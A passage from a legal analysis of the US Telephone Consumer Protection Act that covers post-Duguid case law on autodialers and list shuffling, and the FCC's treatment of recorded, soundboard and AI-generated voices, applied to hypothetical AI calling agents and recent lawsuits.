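The point about voices is fair for recorded calls, but Duguid complained about texts. The Ninth Circuit in 2023 and the Second Circuit in 2024 held that a text message has no "voice" as the statute uses the word. Someone who receives unwanted texts sent to a list of numbers can therefore use neither restriction in subsection (b)(1)(A) and must rely on the do-not-call rules. Those rules would not have helped Duguid, because a security alert meant for somebody else is not a solicitation.

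Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but wrote separately to criticise the majority's "heavy reliance" on the canon (quoted in JD Supra, along with the majority's reply). Alito thought canons describe tendencies in how people use English, and that the sense of a sentence often overrides them. He gave the example of a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet". The canon would apply the neck measurement to the rhinos too, but no reader would understand it that way. His criticism has some force here, because "store" fits awkwardly with "number generator" and a reader going by sense alone might well separate them. The majority replied that difficult ambiguities are bound to arise and that the traditional tools help judges check their assumptions about what words commonly mean.

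### The argument from footnote 7

Like Gadelhak, Duguid had objected that the narrow reading made the word "store" redundant. Sotomayor replied in the opinion's seventh footnote that an autodialer might, for example, use a random number generator to set the order in which it takes numbers "from a preproduced list", and then store them for dialling later.

Plaintiffs' lawyers saw that this example could help them, because almost every marketing system puts its list into some order before sending. If generating an order was enough, a list-based dialer could still be an autodialer on the narrow reading. The result would be close to reading the words as describing the manner of calling, which was the only reading in Barrett's list that no court had adopted. A federal trial court in Texas accepted a version of the argument in 2021, and one in Colorado did so in 2023.

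In March 2022 the Eighth Circuit considered a system that sent promotional texts to people it selected at random from a customer database. The law firm Troutman's *Eighth Circuit Holds Text System That Randomly Selects Phone Numbers From Database* (2022) explains that the court held that producing a number means generating it, so picking an existing number at random was not enough.

The Ninth Circuit discussed the footnote at more length in November 2022. David Borden had entered his phone number on an insurance website to get a quote, and then received texts from eFinancial. He alleged that eFinancial's software gave each potential customer a sequential identification number, and that it used a sequential generator to order its texts by how many days had passed since the person filled in the form. Lee (2022), in *Borden v. eFinancial, LLC*, reasoned that because the definition begins with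 "telephone numbers" and ends with dialling "such numbers", "number" in the middle must also mean a telephone number.

Lee also traced the footnote's example to a brief from PACE, the trade association that had earlier petitioned the FCC about the meaning of "capacity". The numbers on the preproduced list in that brief were randomly or sequentially generated. On this reading, the footnote describes a machine that takes generated numbers from a file and stores them in a random order, not one that texts people who typed their own numbers into a form. This is the courts' best answer because it makes sense of the footnote without changing the holding. It isn't conclusive, since a customer list is also "preproduced" in ordinary English and the footnote doesn't specify where the numbers came from.

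A month later, the Ninth Circuit followed *Borden* in *Brickman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022). Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result only because *Borden* bound him. He wrote that "random or sequential number generator" is a term of art for a computing tool that can generate any kind of number, from single digits to zip codes.

The Second Circuit, which had taken the broad view in 2020, faced the same argument after *Duguid*. Marina Soliman had signed up by text for offers from the sandwich chain Subway. On 1 December 2016 the company's advertising fund texted her an offer. She replied "STOP" and immediately received confirmation that she was off the list, but four days later she received another offer. Her complaint alleged that a random or sequential number generator selected which number on the stored list to text next.

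In May 2024, a majority of the panel ruled against Soliman in *Soliman v. Subway Franchisee Advert. Fund Tr., Ltd*. Chin (2024) interpreted the word "number" much as Lee had. He added that even if footnote 7 supported Soliman, it would be "a stray example" that had to yield to the opinion's main text. He also gave little weight to the FCC's 2003 ruling on predictive dialers, citing the D.C. Circuit's criticism that the agency had taken inconsistent positions.

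Judge Anne Nardacci dissented on this point, arguing that the majority had inserted "telephone" before "number generator", although Congress had not put it there and engineers use the term more broadly. She argued that the majority's reading made "store" redundant and left the consent exception without a purpose, and that Congress had cared about inconvenience to consumers as well as blocked emergency lines. Soliman asked the full court to rehear the case (*Soliman v Subway Petition Rehearing En Banc*, 2024). Two consumer and privacy groups supported the request in *Brief of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the National Consumer Law* (Iorio, Frascella and McBrien, 2024).

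The consumer advocates have the stronger argument about vocabulary. To a programmer, a random number generator is a tool for making numbers of any kind. Barrett refused in 2020 to add the word "generated" to the definition, but later appeals court decisions in effect added "telephone," which excludes the same list-based systems that "generated" would have excluded.

The footnote 7 argument would make a poor rule. If two firms each texted the same thousand customers, one in alphabetical order and the other in an order shuffled by software, the customers would receive the same messages and have the same reasons to object, but only the second firm would have used an autodialer. That firm could escape the statute by sorting its list by surname. Borden's argument about sequential identification numbers would cover too much. Databases routinely number their records in sequence, probably including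 the contact lists on many phones, so the argument would bring back the problem that decided *Duguid*, which was that ordinary phones would count as autodialers.

The courts' reliance on the harms of 1991 is only partly convincing. Lee reasoned, correctly, that calling numbers supplied by customers would seldom block emergency lines or all the lines of one business. But Soliman's complaint was about a message sent after "STOP", and Lee's reasoning doesn't explain why such a message should be lawful. The autodialer definition doesn't address refusals, and no reading of "number generator" could have made it a good rule about them.

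### Capacity and use in Panzarella

*Duguid* left open whether equipment counts as an autodialer if it has a number generator but doesn't use it. Sotomayor wrote in some parts of the opinion that an autodialer must have the "capacity" to use a generator, and in others that it "must use" one.

The Third Circuit considered the question in June 2022. Matthew Panzarella had named his mother and brother as references on his student loans. He fell behind on the payments and stopped responding to the loan servicer, Navient. Over five months, Navient called a number said to be his mother's four times and a number said to be his brother's fifteen times. Navient took both numbers from its borrower records, but its dialing software worked with Microsoft SQL Server, a general-purpose database program that could generate random and sequential ten-digit numbers. The trial court had treated the database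 as separate from the dialer and ruled for Navient.

Rendell (2022), in *Panzarella v. Navient Solutions, Inc*, disagreed and counted the dialer and its database server together, because the software could not run a calling campaign without the server and Congress had used the words "equipment" and "system". The FCC had reasoned the same way in 2015 about the companies that texted a salon's customers. For Rendell, the test was whether the whole system had the present capacity to use a number generator, and the evidence on that conflicted. If it did, many firms that connect a dialer to ordinary database software might own an autodialer without knowing it.

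Navient still won because of how Rendell read the statute's ban on making a call "using" an autodialer. She held that a call violates the ban only if it uses the number generator to produce or store numbers. She gave the example of an imaginary company, Junk Call Corp., whose dialer has a switch with two settings. On "automatic" it dials random or sequential numbers, and on "list" it dials the company's customers. The machine is an autodialer on either setting, but only the calls made on "automatic" are unlawful. Commissioner O'Rielly had suggested a similar reading in 2015, and the D.C. Circuit had left the issue undecided.

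Judge Joseph Greenaway agreed that Navient should win, but he thought the majority had made the definition of an autodialer too broad and then corrected the mistake by narrowing the prohibition. He would have required actual use of a generator in the definition itself, so that Junk Call's dialer would stop being an autodialer when someone switched it to "list". Rendell replied that the broad definition served a purpose by stopping telemarketers from escaping the statute at the outset by arguing about how their particular systems worked.

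Both judges would reach the same result on the same calls, but under Rendell's approach the law regulates an act rather than a kind of machine. This protects ordinary smartphone users, but it creates the problem of proof that the FCC warned about in 2015, because a plaintiff must show which function of a system placed the call.

Chin later counted *Panzarella* among three appeals court decisions holding that an autodialer must generate telephone numbers. That slightly overstates *Panzarella*, because Rendell expressly declined to decide whether Navient's system was an autodialer. But by May 2024, every appeals court that had considered the question since *Duguid* had ruled for the company that called or texted from a list.

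### Attempts to repair the definition

Before the Supreme Court ruled, the FCC tried to clarify part of the definition. An industry group, the P2P Alliance, asked whether peer-to-peer texting platforms were autodialers. On these platforms, which political campaigns use heavily, a volunteer or employee works through a list of contacts and sends each message individually, often with wording someone else wrote. In June 2020 the FCC's consumer bureau answered that the volume of messages did not matter. A platform was not an autodialer if a person had to actively dial each recipient and send each message one at a time, and if the platform could not dial or send any other way. The bureau did not rule on any particular platform because it lacked the facts.

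The ruling accepted a person clicking "send" a thousand times as enough human involvement, so campaigns had an incentive to hire people to click. Less than a year later, *Duguid* made the clicking largely unnecessary under the federal definition, because that definition doesn't cover a platform that texts from a list and has no number generator, even if one employee starts the whole run.

Florida, by contrast, widened its own law. From July 2021, its telephone solicitation statute required prior written consent for sales calls and texts that involved an automated system for the "selection or dialing" of telephone numbers. The statute did not mention a number generator or define "automated system", and the word "or" meant that automating either step was enough. Recipients could sue for $500 a violation, as under the TCPA. Class actions soon followed, many of them about marketing texts.

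In May 2023 the Florida legislature changed "or" to "and", which could matter for texts like the gym's in *Marks*. A Crunch employee selected the recipients and the platform sent the messages. If those had been sales texts in Florida, automated sending would have been enough under the 2021 wording, but under the 2023 wording the gym could argue that a person had selected the recipients. Borden's case would be harder, because he alleged that eFinancial's software chose whom to text next. A court would have to decide whether putting a list in order counts as selecting from it, a question similar to the dispute over footnote 7.

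The same amendment allowed recipients to sue over texts only if they had replied "STOP" and the texts continued more than fifteen days later. That at least makes refusal part of the rule, but it would not have covered the text Soliman sued over, which arrived after four days. The legislature applied the changes to pending class actions that no court had yet certified, so some plaintiffs who had sued under the 2021 wording could no longer rely on it.

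Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey introduced the Do Not Disturb Act in January 2024. It would have extended the federal restrictions to calls and texts sent to stored numbers, reversing the practical effect of *Duguid*. A definition that covers stored numbers needs another way to exclude mobile phones, such as a minimum number of calls or a test of what the person does for each call. Courts had found the second kind of test hard to apply since 2003. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so the federal definition still required a number generator.

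## How the autodialer definition applies to an AI calling agent

Since *Duguid*, whether a system is an autodialer has depended mostly on where its telephone numbers come from, and an AI agent can get numbers in ways that a predictive dialer could not. The insulation firm's agent could take numbers from the firm's customer list, find them on the web, count through a block of numbers, shuffle a list, or make numbers up. If it calls mobile phones without consent, the separate restriction on artificial voices may apply wherever the numbers came from.

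Two parts of the definition are easy to apply. An agent connected to a telephone service can dial. It also counts as "equipment", since a language model, a telephone service and any code the agent runs would presumably form one system, as Navient's dialer and database server did in Rendell's view. The difficult parts are the number generator, the word "capacity", and the ban's requirement that the caller make the call "using" an autodialer.

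| How the agent gets its numbers | Does it make an autodialer call? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Takes them from an uploaded customer list | No | Decided cases |
| Searches the web and decides whom to call | Probably not | Inference from cases about stored lists |
| Writes a program that counts through 10,000 numbers | Yes | The statute's text and *Duguid* |
| Shuffles a list with a random number generator | No in the Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits; less certain elsewhere | Decided cases, with some trial courts disagreeing |
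| Has a language model invent them | Probably yes if the software picks words by a random draw, probably not otherwise | Inference only |

### Customer lists and web searches

Courts have largely settled that a system that only dials numbers from an uploaded list is not an autodialer. TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026), a legal blog post, describes a recent case in which the plaintiff, Ksiazkiewicz, admitted that the caller got her number from her. The court dismissed her autodialer claim because she had to allege a system that generates the numbers it dials. According to the post, this is the majority position, though probably not the only reading *Duguid* allows. Using a generative agent doesn't change the result, because the numbers still come from the list even if the agent holds a different conversation with each customer and decides whom to call back.

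Now suppose the firm supplies no list. The agent reads planning records and property listings, works out which houses probably have poor insulation, and looks up the owners' numbers. The Eighth Circuit held in 2022 that producing a number means generating it. The agent has only found existing numbers, so it hasn't produced them in that sense, even though in ordinary English it has "produced" a list of people to call. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning in *Fluker v. Ally Financial* supports the same conclusion. According to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the court thought that calls about a specific car loan suggested targeted dialling, which is inconsistent with random or sequential generation. The agent's calls are also targeted, because it studies each house before ringing the owner.

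These cases, however, concerned numbers already in a company's records. Lee was comfortable excluding customer lists partly because police and fire departments would presumably not be on them. An agent searching the web could find such numbers, since hospitals and fire stations publish theirs, and a company's staff page may show a run of consecutive lines. A badly instructed agent could therefore cause the harms Congress worried about in 1991 without using a number generator, although the statute's text still seems to exclude it.

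### A program that counts, and an agent that could write one

If the firm asks for calls to everyone in a district, the agent might write a few lines of code that take the first six digits of a local number, add each ending from 0000 to 9999 in order, and dial the results. This code is a sequential number generator, and it fits the U.S. Supreme Court's description in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) of autodialers as machines that let companies "dial random or sequential blocks of telephone numbers automatically".

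The autodialer definition would still apply if the firm saved the 10,000 generated numbers to a file and dialled them the next day. The Court pointed to patents from as early as 1988 for devices that used a random number generator to store numbers for later dialling. If the same woman's number appeared in both the customer file and the generated file, the autodialer ban would apply only to a call made from the generated file. The definition would apply even though nobody at the firm asked for the program, but the firm's ignorance might save it from triple damages.

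The answer is less clear if the agent could write this program but never does. It would need only a sentence of instruction, with no new software to install. That looks like a stronger case for capacity than Navient's database software, on which Rendell left the question open.

This kind of capacity is widespread. A phone with an assistant that can write code and place calls could run the same program, so a court that treated the firm's agent as an autodialer would have to treat the phone as one too. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both refused to accept that result. A court could answer that an agent without the program is only able to build an autodialer, as any programmer with a laptop is. That distinction works for the programmer but is fairly weak for software that writes the program and runs it in one step.

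The agent's permissions may be a better basis for deciding whether it is an autodialer. The definition requires the capacity both to generate numbers and "to dial such numbers". If the firm blocks the agent from calling anything outside the uploaded list, the agent can still write the counting program but cannot dial the numbers the program produces. Two firms using the same model could therefore get different results because only one restricted the model's telephone access, though no court seems to have tested this reasoning. It also would not exclude a personal assistant that can call any number.

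The requirement that a caller be "using" an autodialer limits liability. Rendell compared this wording to an old Supreme Court dispute about "using" a firearm, in which Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the phrase meant using it as a firearm. She also cited the FCC chairman's 1991 warning to Congress that not every use of an automatic dialling machine was harmful. On her approach, a firm whose agent rings customers from a list is not using the agent as an autodialer, whatever else the agent could do. The Ninth Circuit would probably excuse the same calls for a different reason, since it requires an autodialer to generate telephone numbers. A general-purpose agent may therefore have the capacity of an autodialer without creating liability for ordinary calls, but this protection comes from particular appeals courts and not from a Supreme Court holding.

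### Shuffling a list

An agent might shuffle its customer list to avoid always calling the same people first. The plaintiffs in the Eighth Circuit's 2022 case challenged almost exactly this practice and lost. As Troutman explains, employees typed contacts into a database, and a user filtered them and chose how many to text. The software then shuffled the matching contacts, which the court compared to shuffling a deck of cards, and took recipients from the top. According to *TCPA Tracker* (2022), a legal newsletter, the plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit's *Brickman* case made a similar argument about Facebook's birthday announcements and also lost.

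The best argument on the other side is in the privacy group EPIC's (2023) brief in *Soliman*, which argued that "telephone numbers to be called" are numbers a campaign has specifically chosen for imminent calling. On this reading, a number in a database becomes a telephone number to be called only when the software picks it, so a random number generator that does the picking has "produced" one. This explains how a dialer could use a generator on numbers that already exist. The Second Circuit nevertheless ruled against Soliman.

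Trial courts in Texas and Colorado accepted the footnote 7 argument. National Law Review contrasts the Ninth Circuit, where a system must create the phone numbers randomly, with jurisdictions where random ordering or storage can be enough. A firm with customers across the country therefore cannot treat shuffling its call list as safe, even though shuffling doesn't change who gets called.

### Numbers that a language model invents

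In the last case, an agent writes plausible telephone numbers and calls them. Whether it uses a random number generator depends on how a language model produces text.

A model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software then chooses one, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to those probabilities. The draw uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program whose output looks random but follows a fixed calculation.

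To simplify, suppose that each digit is one token and that the model has reached the last four digits of a number. It gives 2 a probability of 40 per cent, 5 a probability of 20 per cent, and each of the other eight digits 5 per cent. The generator supplies a value between 0 and 1. A value below 0.40 selects 2, a value from 0.40 up to 0.60 selects 5, and the other digits share the rest of the range. If the value is 0.53, the software writes 5. If the most likely digit has a 40 per cent chance at all four steps, the most likely ending will appear in only about 2.6 per cent of attempts (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

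A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If one token is *r* times as probable as another at a temperature of 1, it is *r* to the power of 1/*T* times as probable at temperature *T*. In the example, the token "2" is twice as probable as the token "5" at a temperature of 1, four times as probable at 0.5, and 1,024 times as probable at 0.1. At zero, the software by convention skips the draw and always picks the most likely token.

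This agent probably satisfies the definition when sampling is on, even on Lee's narrow reading. It generates telephone numbers that were on no list, choosing their digits by a random draw. An ordinary random-dialling program does much the same, except that it gives each digit an equal chance. Unequal chances do not obviously matter, since a loaded die is still random. The agent's calls would also reach unlisted numbers and perhaps emergency lines, and preventing such calls was the original reason for the definition.

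There are two reasonable objections to treating a language model as a number generator. First, the model may be reproducing a number from its training text, such as a local plumber's, which is closer to retrieving a number than generating one. This objection would cover some calls but not a run of invented numbers. The second objection is more serious. A court might think Congress meant a device built to generate numbers, not a text generator that can also write them. However, the definition depends on what the equipment has the capacity to do and does not mention what it was built for.

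With sampling off, the model no longer picks digits at random, so the same request should produce the same digits. If the firm asks for a list of a thousand numbers, the text before each number determines it. A list that runs 0101, 0102, 0103 would still be sequential, but if the list jumps around in a fixed, irregular pattern, it is hard to call the method either random or sequential. The people who answer would notice no difference, because a machine has made up their number and called it whether sampling is on or off.

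So one software setting could decide whether the firm owes $500 a call. JD Supra reports that many companies already disable the random-number feature on their dialling equipment in the hope of avoiding liability. A court that looked only at capacity might say the setting makes no difference because anyone can change it back, but under Rendell's test it would matter which setting the agent used for the call. A firm that rents its model from another company may not know the setting.

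Sampling also greatly broadens the argument about shuffled lists. When an agent chooses which customer to call next, it may write the choice as text, and the same random draw then helps select the name. EPIC argued, about campaign dialers, that using a random number generator to pick from a stored list is enough. If so, an agent working through an ordinary customer list could be an autodialer whenever sampling is on. EPIC was not writing about language models, and it maintained that its reading would not be too broad. The Ninth Circuit's reading avoids this result because it requires generated telephone numbers, a practical advantage that the judges had no reason to consider in 2022.

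### What plaintiffs have argued about AI systems

The clearest ruling on whether an AI system is an autodialer is *Trupia v. Bob Moore Enterprises LLC* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma. Anthony Trupia had arranged a car service with the company and later received two texts from "Amber", who offered to book his next visit. He argued that the texts came from an autodialer because they were generic and automated, and because an employee had told him that Amber was an AI virtual assistant. The court held that neither fact suggested the use of a random or sequential number generator. It dismissed the claim without allowing him to try again, since his account showed that the company had his number from the earlier appointment.

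Trupia had no lawyer, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts. But his argument shows how the statutory meaning of automation differs from the ordinary one. Evidence that a machine wrote the messages did not show where the phone number came from. Mintz reports that the volume of calls did not help the plaintiff in *Fluker* either.

Later the same month, another plaintiff without a lawyer did better in the same federal district. National Law Review's *ATDS Claims Survive* (2025) describes *Ioszpe v. Unifin*, in which a man said that an apparent debt collector called him from four local numbers, didn't show its name on the caller ID, and kept him waiting when he answered. The court let his autodialer claim continue. A wait on the line suggests a predictive dialer, which need not generate the numbers it calls. The wait is even weaker evidence with an AI agent, which can answer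 at once or may pause to process speech.

A plaintiff who gets past this stage still needs evidence from inside the system. In *Guthrie v. PHH Mortgage* (2023), the company swore that it had never used a generator to produce and dial a number. According to the law firm Manatt, the Fourth Circuit had to consider what a consumer must show to rebut such a denial. With an agent, the evidence might be a temperature setting or a short program that the agent deleted after running it. The deployer would itself need good logs to know whether its denial was true.

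Some plaintiffs are instead relying on parts of the statute that do not require a court to determine how a system chose a number. TCPAWorld's *OpenAI Liable for Robocalls Texts* (2025) describes *Lowry v. OpenAI*, a suit to hold OpenAI directly liable for texts that another business sent. The proposed class is people on the do-not-call list who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform. In February 2026, borrowers' lawyers sued the Michigan lender Mortgage One Funding over alleged AI cold calls, and Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on the restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices.

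### The capable agent and the shuffled list

The two errors in the definition are easiest to see with texts, because the voice restriction does not apply to them. Suppose the insulation firm's agent finds a thousand homeowners on the web who have never heard of the firm, and texts each a different message about the state of their loft. Suppose also that a garden centre uses a program that shuffles a list of 300 customers and then texts them about a spring sale. The customers gave their numbers but never agreed in writing to marketing texts.

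In a court that accepts random ordering as enough to make a system an autodialer, the garden centre could owe at least $150,000. The business using the AI agent would probably owe nothing under the autodialer restriction if the agent's software always took the most likely token, even though the agent contacted more people, all of them strangers, and chose them itself. In the Ninth Circuit, neither business would have used an autodialer, so the garden centre would not be liable under the restriction, and the thousand strangers would have to rely on the do-not-call rules for protection.

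## 2016 to 2026: recorded, artificial and generated voices

If the insulation firm's agent calls a thousand strangers instead of texting them, the source of their numbers matters much less, because the TCPA's restriction on artificial or prerecorded voices may apply anyway. A tape that plays to whoever answers is clearly a prerecorded voice. The hard cases began with a product that played recordings under the control of a person listening to the call.

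### Soundboards

A soundboard, also called an avatar, is a calling system in which a live operator plays recorded clips instead of speaking. If the person who answers says they are in the middle of dinner, the operator understands the remark and chooses to play a recorded apology and an offer to call back later.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dealt with these systems before the FCC did. Its Telemarketing Sales Rule forbids most sales calls that deliver a "prerecorded message" to people who have not agreed to them in writing. In September 2009, FTC staff told a soundboard company that this restriction did not cover its calls. They withdrew that advice in November 2016. By then, operators were running several conversations at once, and people had complained that the voice on the line did not respond to what they said. Staff also thought the rule's wording covered soundboard calls even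 when an operator handled only one at a time, because the calls still delivered prerecorded messages.

An industry group challenged the new letter. Hutnik (2017), in *Judge Upholds FTC Staff Opinion that Avatar Calls are Prerecorded Messages*, reports that a federal trial court in Washington sided with the FTC in April 2017. The D.C. Circuit set that judgment aside a year later without deciding whether the staff were right, because it considered the letter advice, not a final decision that a court could review.

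The same dispute arose under the TCPA in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services*. Yodel Technologies had used soundboards to make calls for NorthStar, a home-security company. In July 2019 a federal court in Oklahoma held that those calls needed prior consent, and consumer groups relied on that decision in NCLC's *Yodel Petition Comments*. NorthStar had already asked the FCC to rule that the statute doesn't cover soundboards. *FCC Solicits Comments on NorthStar Soundboard Technology Petition* describes its fallback request, which was to exempt soundboards only where an operator talks to one person at a time.

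Yodel filed its own petition that September, two months after the Oklahoma decision. Yodel argued, according to National Law Review, that a person selects and presents the clips in real time, and that the FCC's 1992 order was meant to cover only calls recorded from beginning to end. If the FCC disagreed, Yodel asked for a waiver for calls made before 12 May 2017, when the FTC staff's reversal took effect.

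NCLC answered that the law still covers a recorded call when the recording is interactive. The FCC's rules require recorded sales calls to include an interactive way to opt out, by voice or keypress, so the agency expected some recordings to respond to the listener. NCLC added that the statute covers autodialed calls even when a live agent does the talking. This second argument is weaker, because Congress restricted autodialed calls for the way they are dialed.

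NorthStar's fallback, which would limit each operator to one call at a time, was the better industry argument. An operator who spends three minutes on each call can complete 20 an hour one at a time, or 60 if she runs three at once. Under a one-call limit, a soundboard call would need about as much labour as an ordinary sales call, so recordings would no longer make it cheap to place unwanted calls. But the statute restricts the voice and does not mention labour. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Denies TCPA Petitions* records that the bureau denied both companies' petitions in December 2020, reasoning that a live agent choosing the clips "does not negate the clear statutory prohibition" on starting a call with a recorded voice.

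### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

The FCC opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, suggesting that they skip the state's presidential primary and "save" their votes for the general election. The FCC adopted its ruling on AI voices on 2 February and released it on 8 February. The ruling mentions New Hampshire only in a footnote and in a separate statement by Commissioner Geoffrey Starks, though its timing made it look like a response to the calls.

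The FCC reasoned that no person is speaking on a call that uses an AI-generated voice, and that voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a particular person from recordings, "artificially simulates a human voice". If an AI system plays a stored recording, the call also uses a prerecorded voice. The FCC therefore required consent for both kinds of call, and written consent for sales calls. No one who commented during the inquiry opposed these conclusions.

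The FCC cited the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Trim v. Reward Zone*, which described an artificial voice as including a humanlike sound "originated by artificial intelligence". But Trim had complained about text messages, and the court was explaining why a text has no voice. It did not rule on AI voices.

The FCC then rejected the argument that a conversational system is more like an employee than a recording, refusing any exception for technologies that "purport to provide the equivalent of a live agent". It also extended the soundboard ruling to AI, so a person's presence on the call makes no difference. The insulation firm still needs consent even if a manager listens to the agent's calls and can interrupt at any time. This follows fairly easily from the soundboard case, where consent was required even though the operator chose every sentence, because a manager who mostly listens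 has less control than that operator did.

The ruling played little part in punishing the New Hampshire calls, because the penalties did not depend on whether a voice was artificial. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for faking the number that voters saw. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million and to comply more strictly with the rules on verifying callers' numbers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026).

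The Congressional Research Service also says that a call in a cloned voice is not legally a robocall unless the caller also uses an autodialer. That is wrong under the FCC's ruling and hard to reconcile with the statute, which joins the two restrictions with "or". The mistake would matter a great deal in practice, because a scammer who clones a grandson's voice to call one grandmother does not need an autodialer.

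### The 2024 proposal and people who speak through machines

The rules the FCC proposed in August 2024 would require anyone making an "AI-generated call" by voice to say at the start that they are using AI. Existing rules require only that callers using an artificial or recorded voice identify who is responsible for the call.

The FCC's proposed definition of "AI-generated call" does not extend the law's reach over voice calls, because it covers only voices that are already "artificial or prerecorded" under the statute. The FCC itself asked whether it needed a definition at all. For texts, the proposed disclosure duty would apply only when the sender used an autodialer, and after *Duguid* hardly any system that texts from a list counts as one. A company could have an AI agent write individual messages to a million customers without having to disclose it, because their numbers came from a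 database.

The proposal also dealt with consent that people had given years earlier. A patient who once agreed to artificial or prerecorded calls probably expected a voice reading out the time of her appointment. Because the 2024 ruling put AI voices in the same category, her clinic can argue that the old form also permits an agent that answers questions and tries to persuade her to book something else. The FCC proposed that consent forms mention AI, and asked whether callers should be able to keep relying on consents they already had. This would spare callers from asking many customers for consent again, but it would extend the patient's consent well beyond the reminders she probably had in mind.

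Some people with speech or hearing disabilities use devices that speak for them. A man who types "I'll be home at six" and has a device say it to his wife's mobile is using an artificial voice, and in the FCC's sense a person is not speaking the words. The proposal would have exempted such callers from the consent and identification requirements, whether or not the device used AI, provided that they did not advertise. The FCC expected few such calls, mostly to friends and family.

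The exemption is sensible, but the need for it points to a flaw in the 2024 reasoning. The man composed the sentence, chose whom to call and is waiting for an answer. He left only the making of the sound to a machine, but the FCC's test depends on that step. The agency could fix the result by considering who the caller is, but the same flaw affects anyone else who supplies the words and has a machine speak them.

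The FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal by December 2026. Bills pending in Congress in May 2026 partly overlapped with the proposal. The QUIET Act would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human, and would double the maximum penalties for using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Another bill would apply existing technical standards to AI-generated messages, including a duty to release the recipient's line within five seconds of notification that the recipient has hung up.

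### Why the ruling carries less weight than it did

When the FCC released its AI ruling, two doctrines protected it. One required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024.

The second came from the Hobbs Act, which lets people challenge an FCC order directly in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Many trial courts had concluded that once the 60 days passed, they had to apply the order in every later case, even if they thought the agency had misread the statute. *McLaughlin*, the junk-fax case, ended that practice in June 2025. A firm sued over an AI call in 2026 can therefore argue that the FCC's 2024 ruling was wrong, even though no one challenged it at the time.

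The FCC's choice of procedure makes the ruling depend even more on the wording of the statute. Cooley's *FCC* (2024) explains that the November 2023 inquiry proposed no rule, so the agency could not use it to adopt one. The FCC could only clarify what the law already required. If a court finds that "artificial" never covered AI voices, the ruling gives plaintiffs no separate regulation to rely on.

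Much of the enforcement happens through private lawsuits, so trial judges' views matter. The government often fails to collect the penalties it imposes. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued collection in two.

A judge interpreting the phrase without relying on the FCC would probably reach the same result for an ordinary AI caller. "Artificial" has to mean something different from "prerecorded", or Congress would not have needed both words. Speech synthesisers already existed in 1991, and a voice that software generates during the call is about the clearest example of an artificial voice that isn't prerecorded, even if the system can converse.

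A defendant has a better argument when the call goes to a home landline. The clause on residential lines covers a call that uses such a voice "to deliver a message", and the defendant could say that a conversation is not a message. But an agent that starts with "I'm calling about your loft insulation" has delivered a message before the householder speaks. The clause on mobile phones does not contain the words "to deliver a message", so the argument would not help a firm that calls mobiles.

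### Steidinger and the meaning of "telephone call"

In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision, which lets someone sue after receiving "more than one telephone call" within twelve months. Consumers had sued under that provision over marketing calls and texts for home sleep tests. The FCC had treated texts as calls for many years, but the court held that after *McLaughlin* it did not have to follow the agency.

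WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) describes the ruling as the first appeals court decision on this question since *McLaughlin*, and stresses its limits. The ruling binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It interprets only the do-not-call provision, so "call" might still include a text in the autodialer restriction. It does not affect state laws that expressly cover texts.

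The decision removes one of the last federal protections that people texted by an AI agent could enforce themselves. The thousand homeowners whom the insulation firm's agent found on the web and texted had little besides the do-not-call rules to rely on, and in Chicago they can no longer sue under those rules either.

If the same agent phones the same people and speaks its message, a literal interpretation of the statute is worse for the firm, because this is clearly a telephone call and the voice is very probably artificial. Judges who interpret the statute literally are therefore likely to treat AI calls and AI texts quite differently, even when the same model produces both from the same instruction. Some difference is reasonable because a call is more intrusive than a text, but it is harder to see why the private claim should not cover texts at all.

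### Lawsuits over AI voices

The suits that might test the FCC's ruling are recent and include *Lamb v. Mortgage One Funding*, the Michigan case about AI cold calls, and the Texas class action of July 2026 against law firms. No court seems to have decided directly whether a conversational AI system uses an "artificial voice". *Trim* and the FCC's ruling both suggest that it does, but neither binds a trial judge in Michigan or Texas on the question.

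Before a court can reach that question, a plaintiff has to give reasons to think the voice was artificial. This was easy with an old recording, which kept talking when someone interrupted it, but a good conversational agent stops, apologises and answers. The plaintiff may have noticed a short delay before each reply, or the same sentence in the same tone on two calls, but a tired employee reading from a script can sound much the same.

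The person who answers can no longer tell from the call whether the law applies, while the firm knows exactly which software it used. In this respect, the restriction on voices has begun to resemble the restriction on number generators. Requiring callers to disclose AI at the start of the call would help when they are honest, but plaintiffs suing dishonest callers would still need recordings, invoices from the software supplier or the system's logs.

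### The Club for Growth petition

Club for Growth filed its petition on political robocalls on 31 August 2026. The group asks the agency to lift the consent requirement for noncommercial political calls to mobile phones, whoever makes them. It accepts the 2024 ruling that AI voices need consent, although *McLaughlin* would have made that ruling easier to dispute in court.

The proposed conditions already apply to noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), a caller could ring the same line no more than three times in 30 days, and would have to provide an automated way to opt out and keep its own do-not-call list. The recipient could not be charged for the call. The group cites FCC exemptions for calls about parcel deliveries and bank accounts as precedents.

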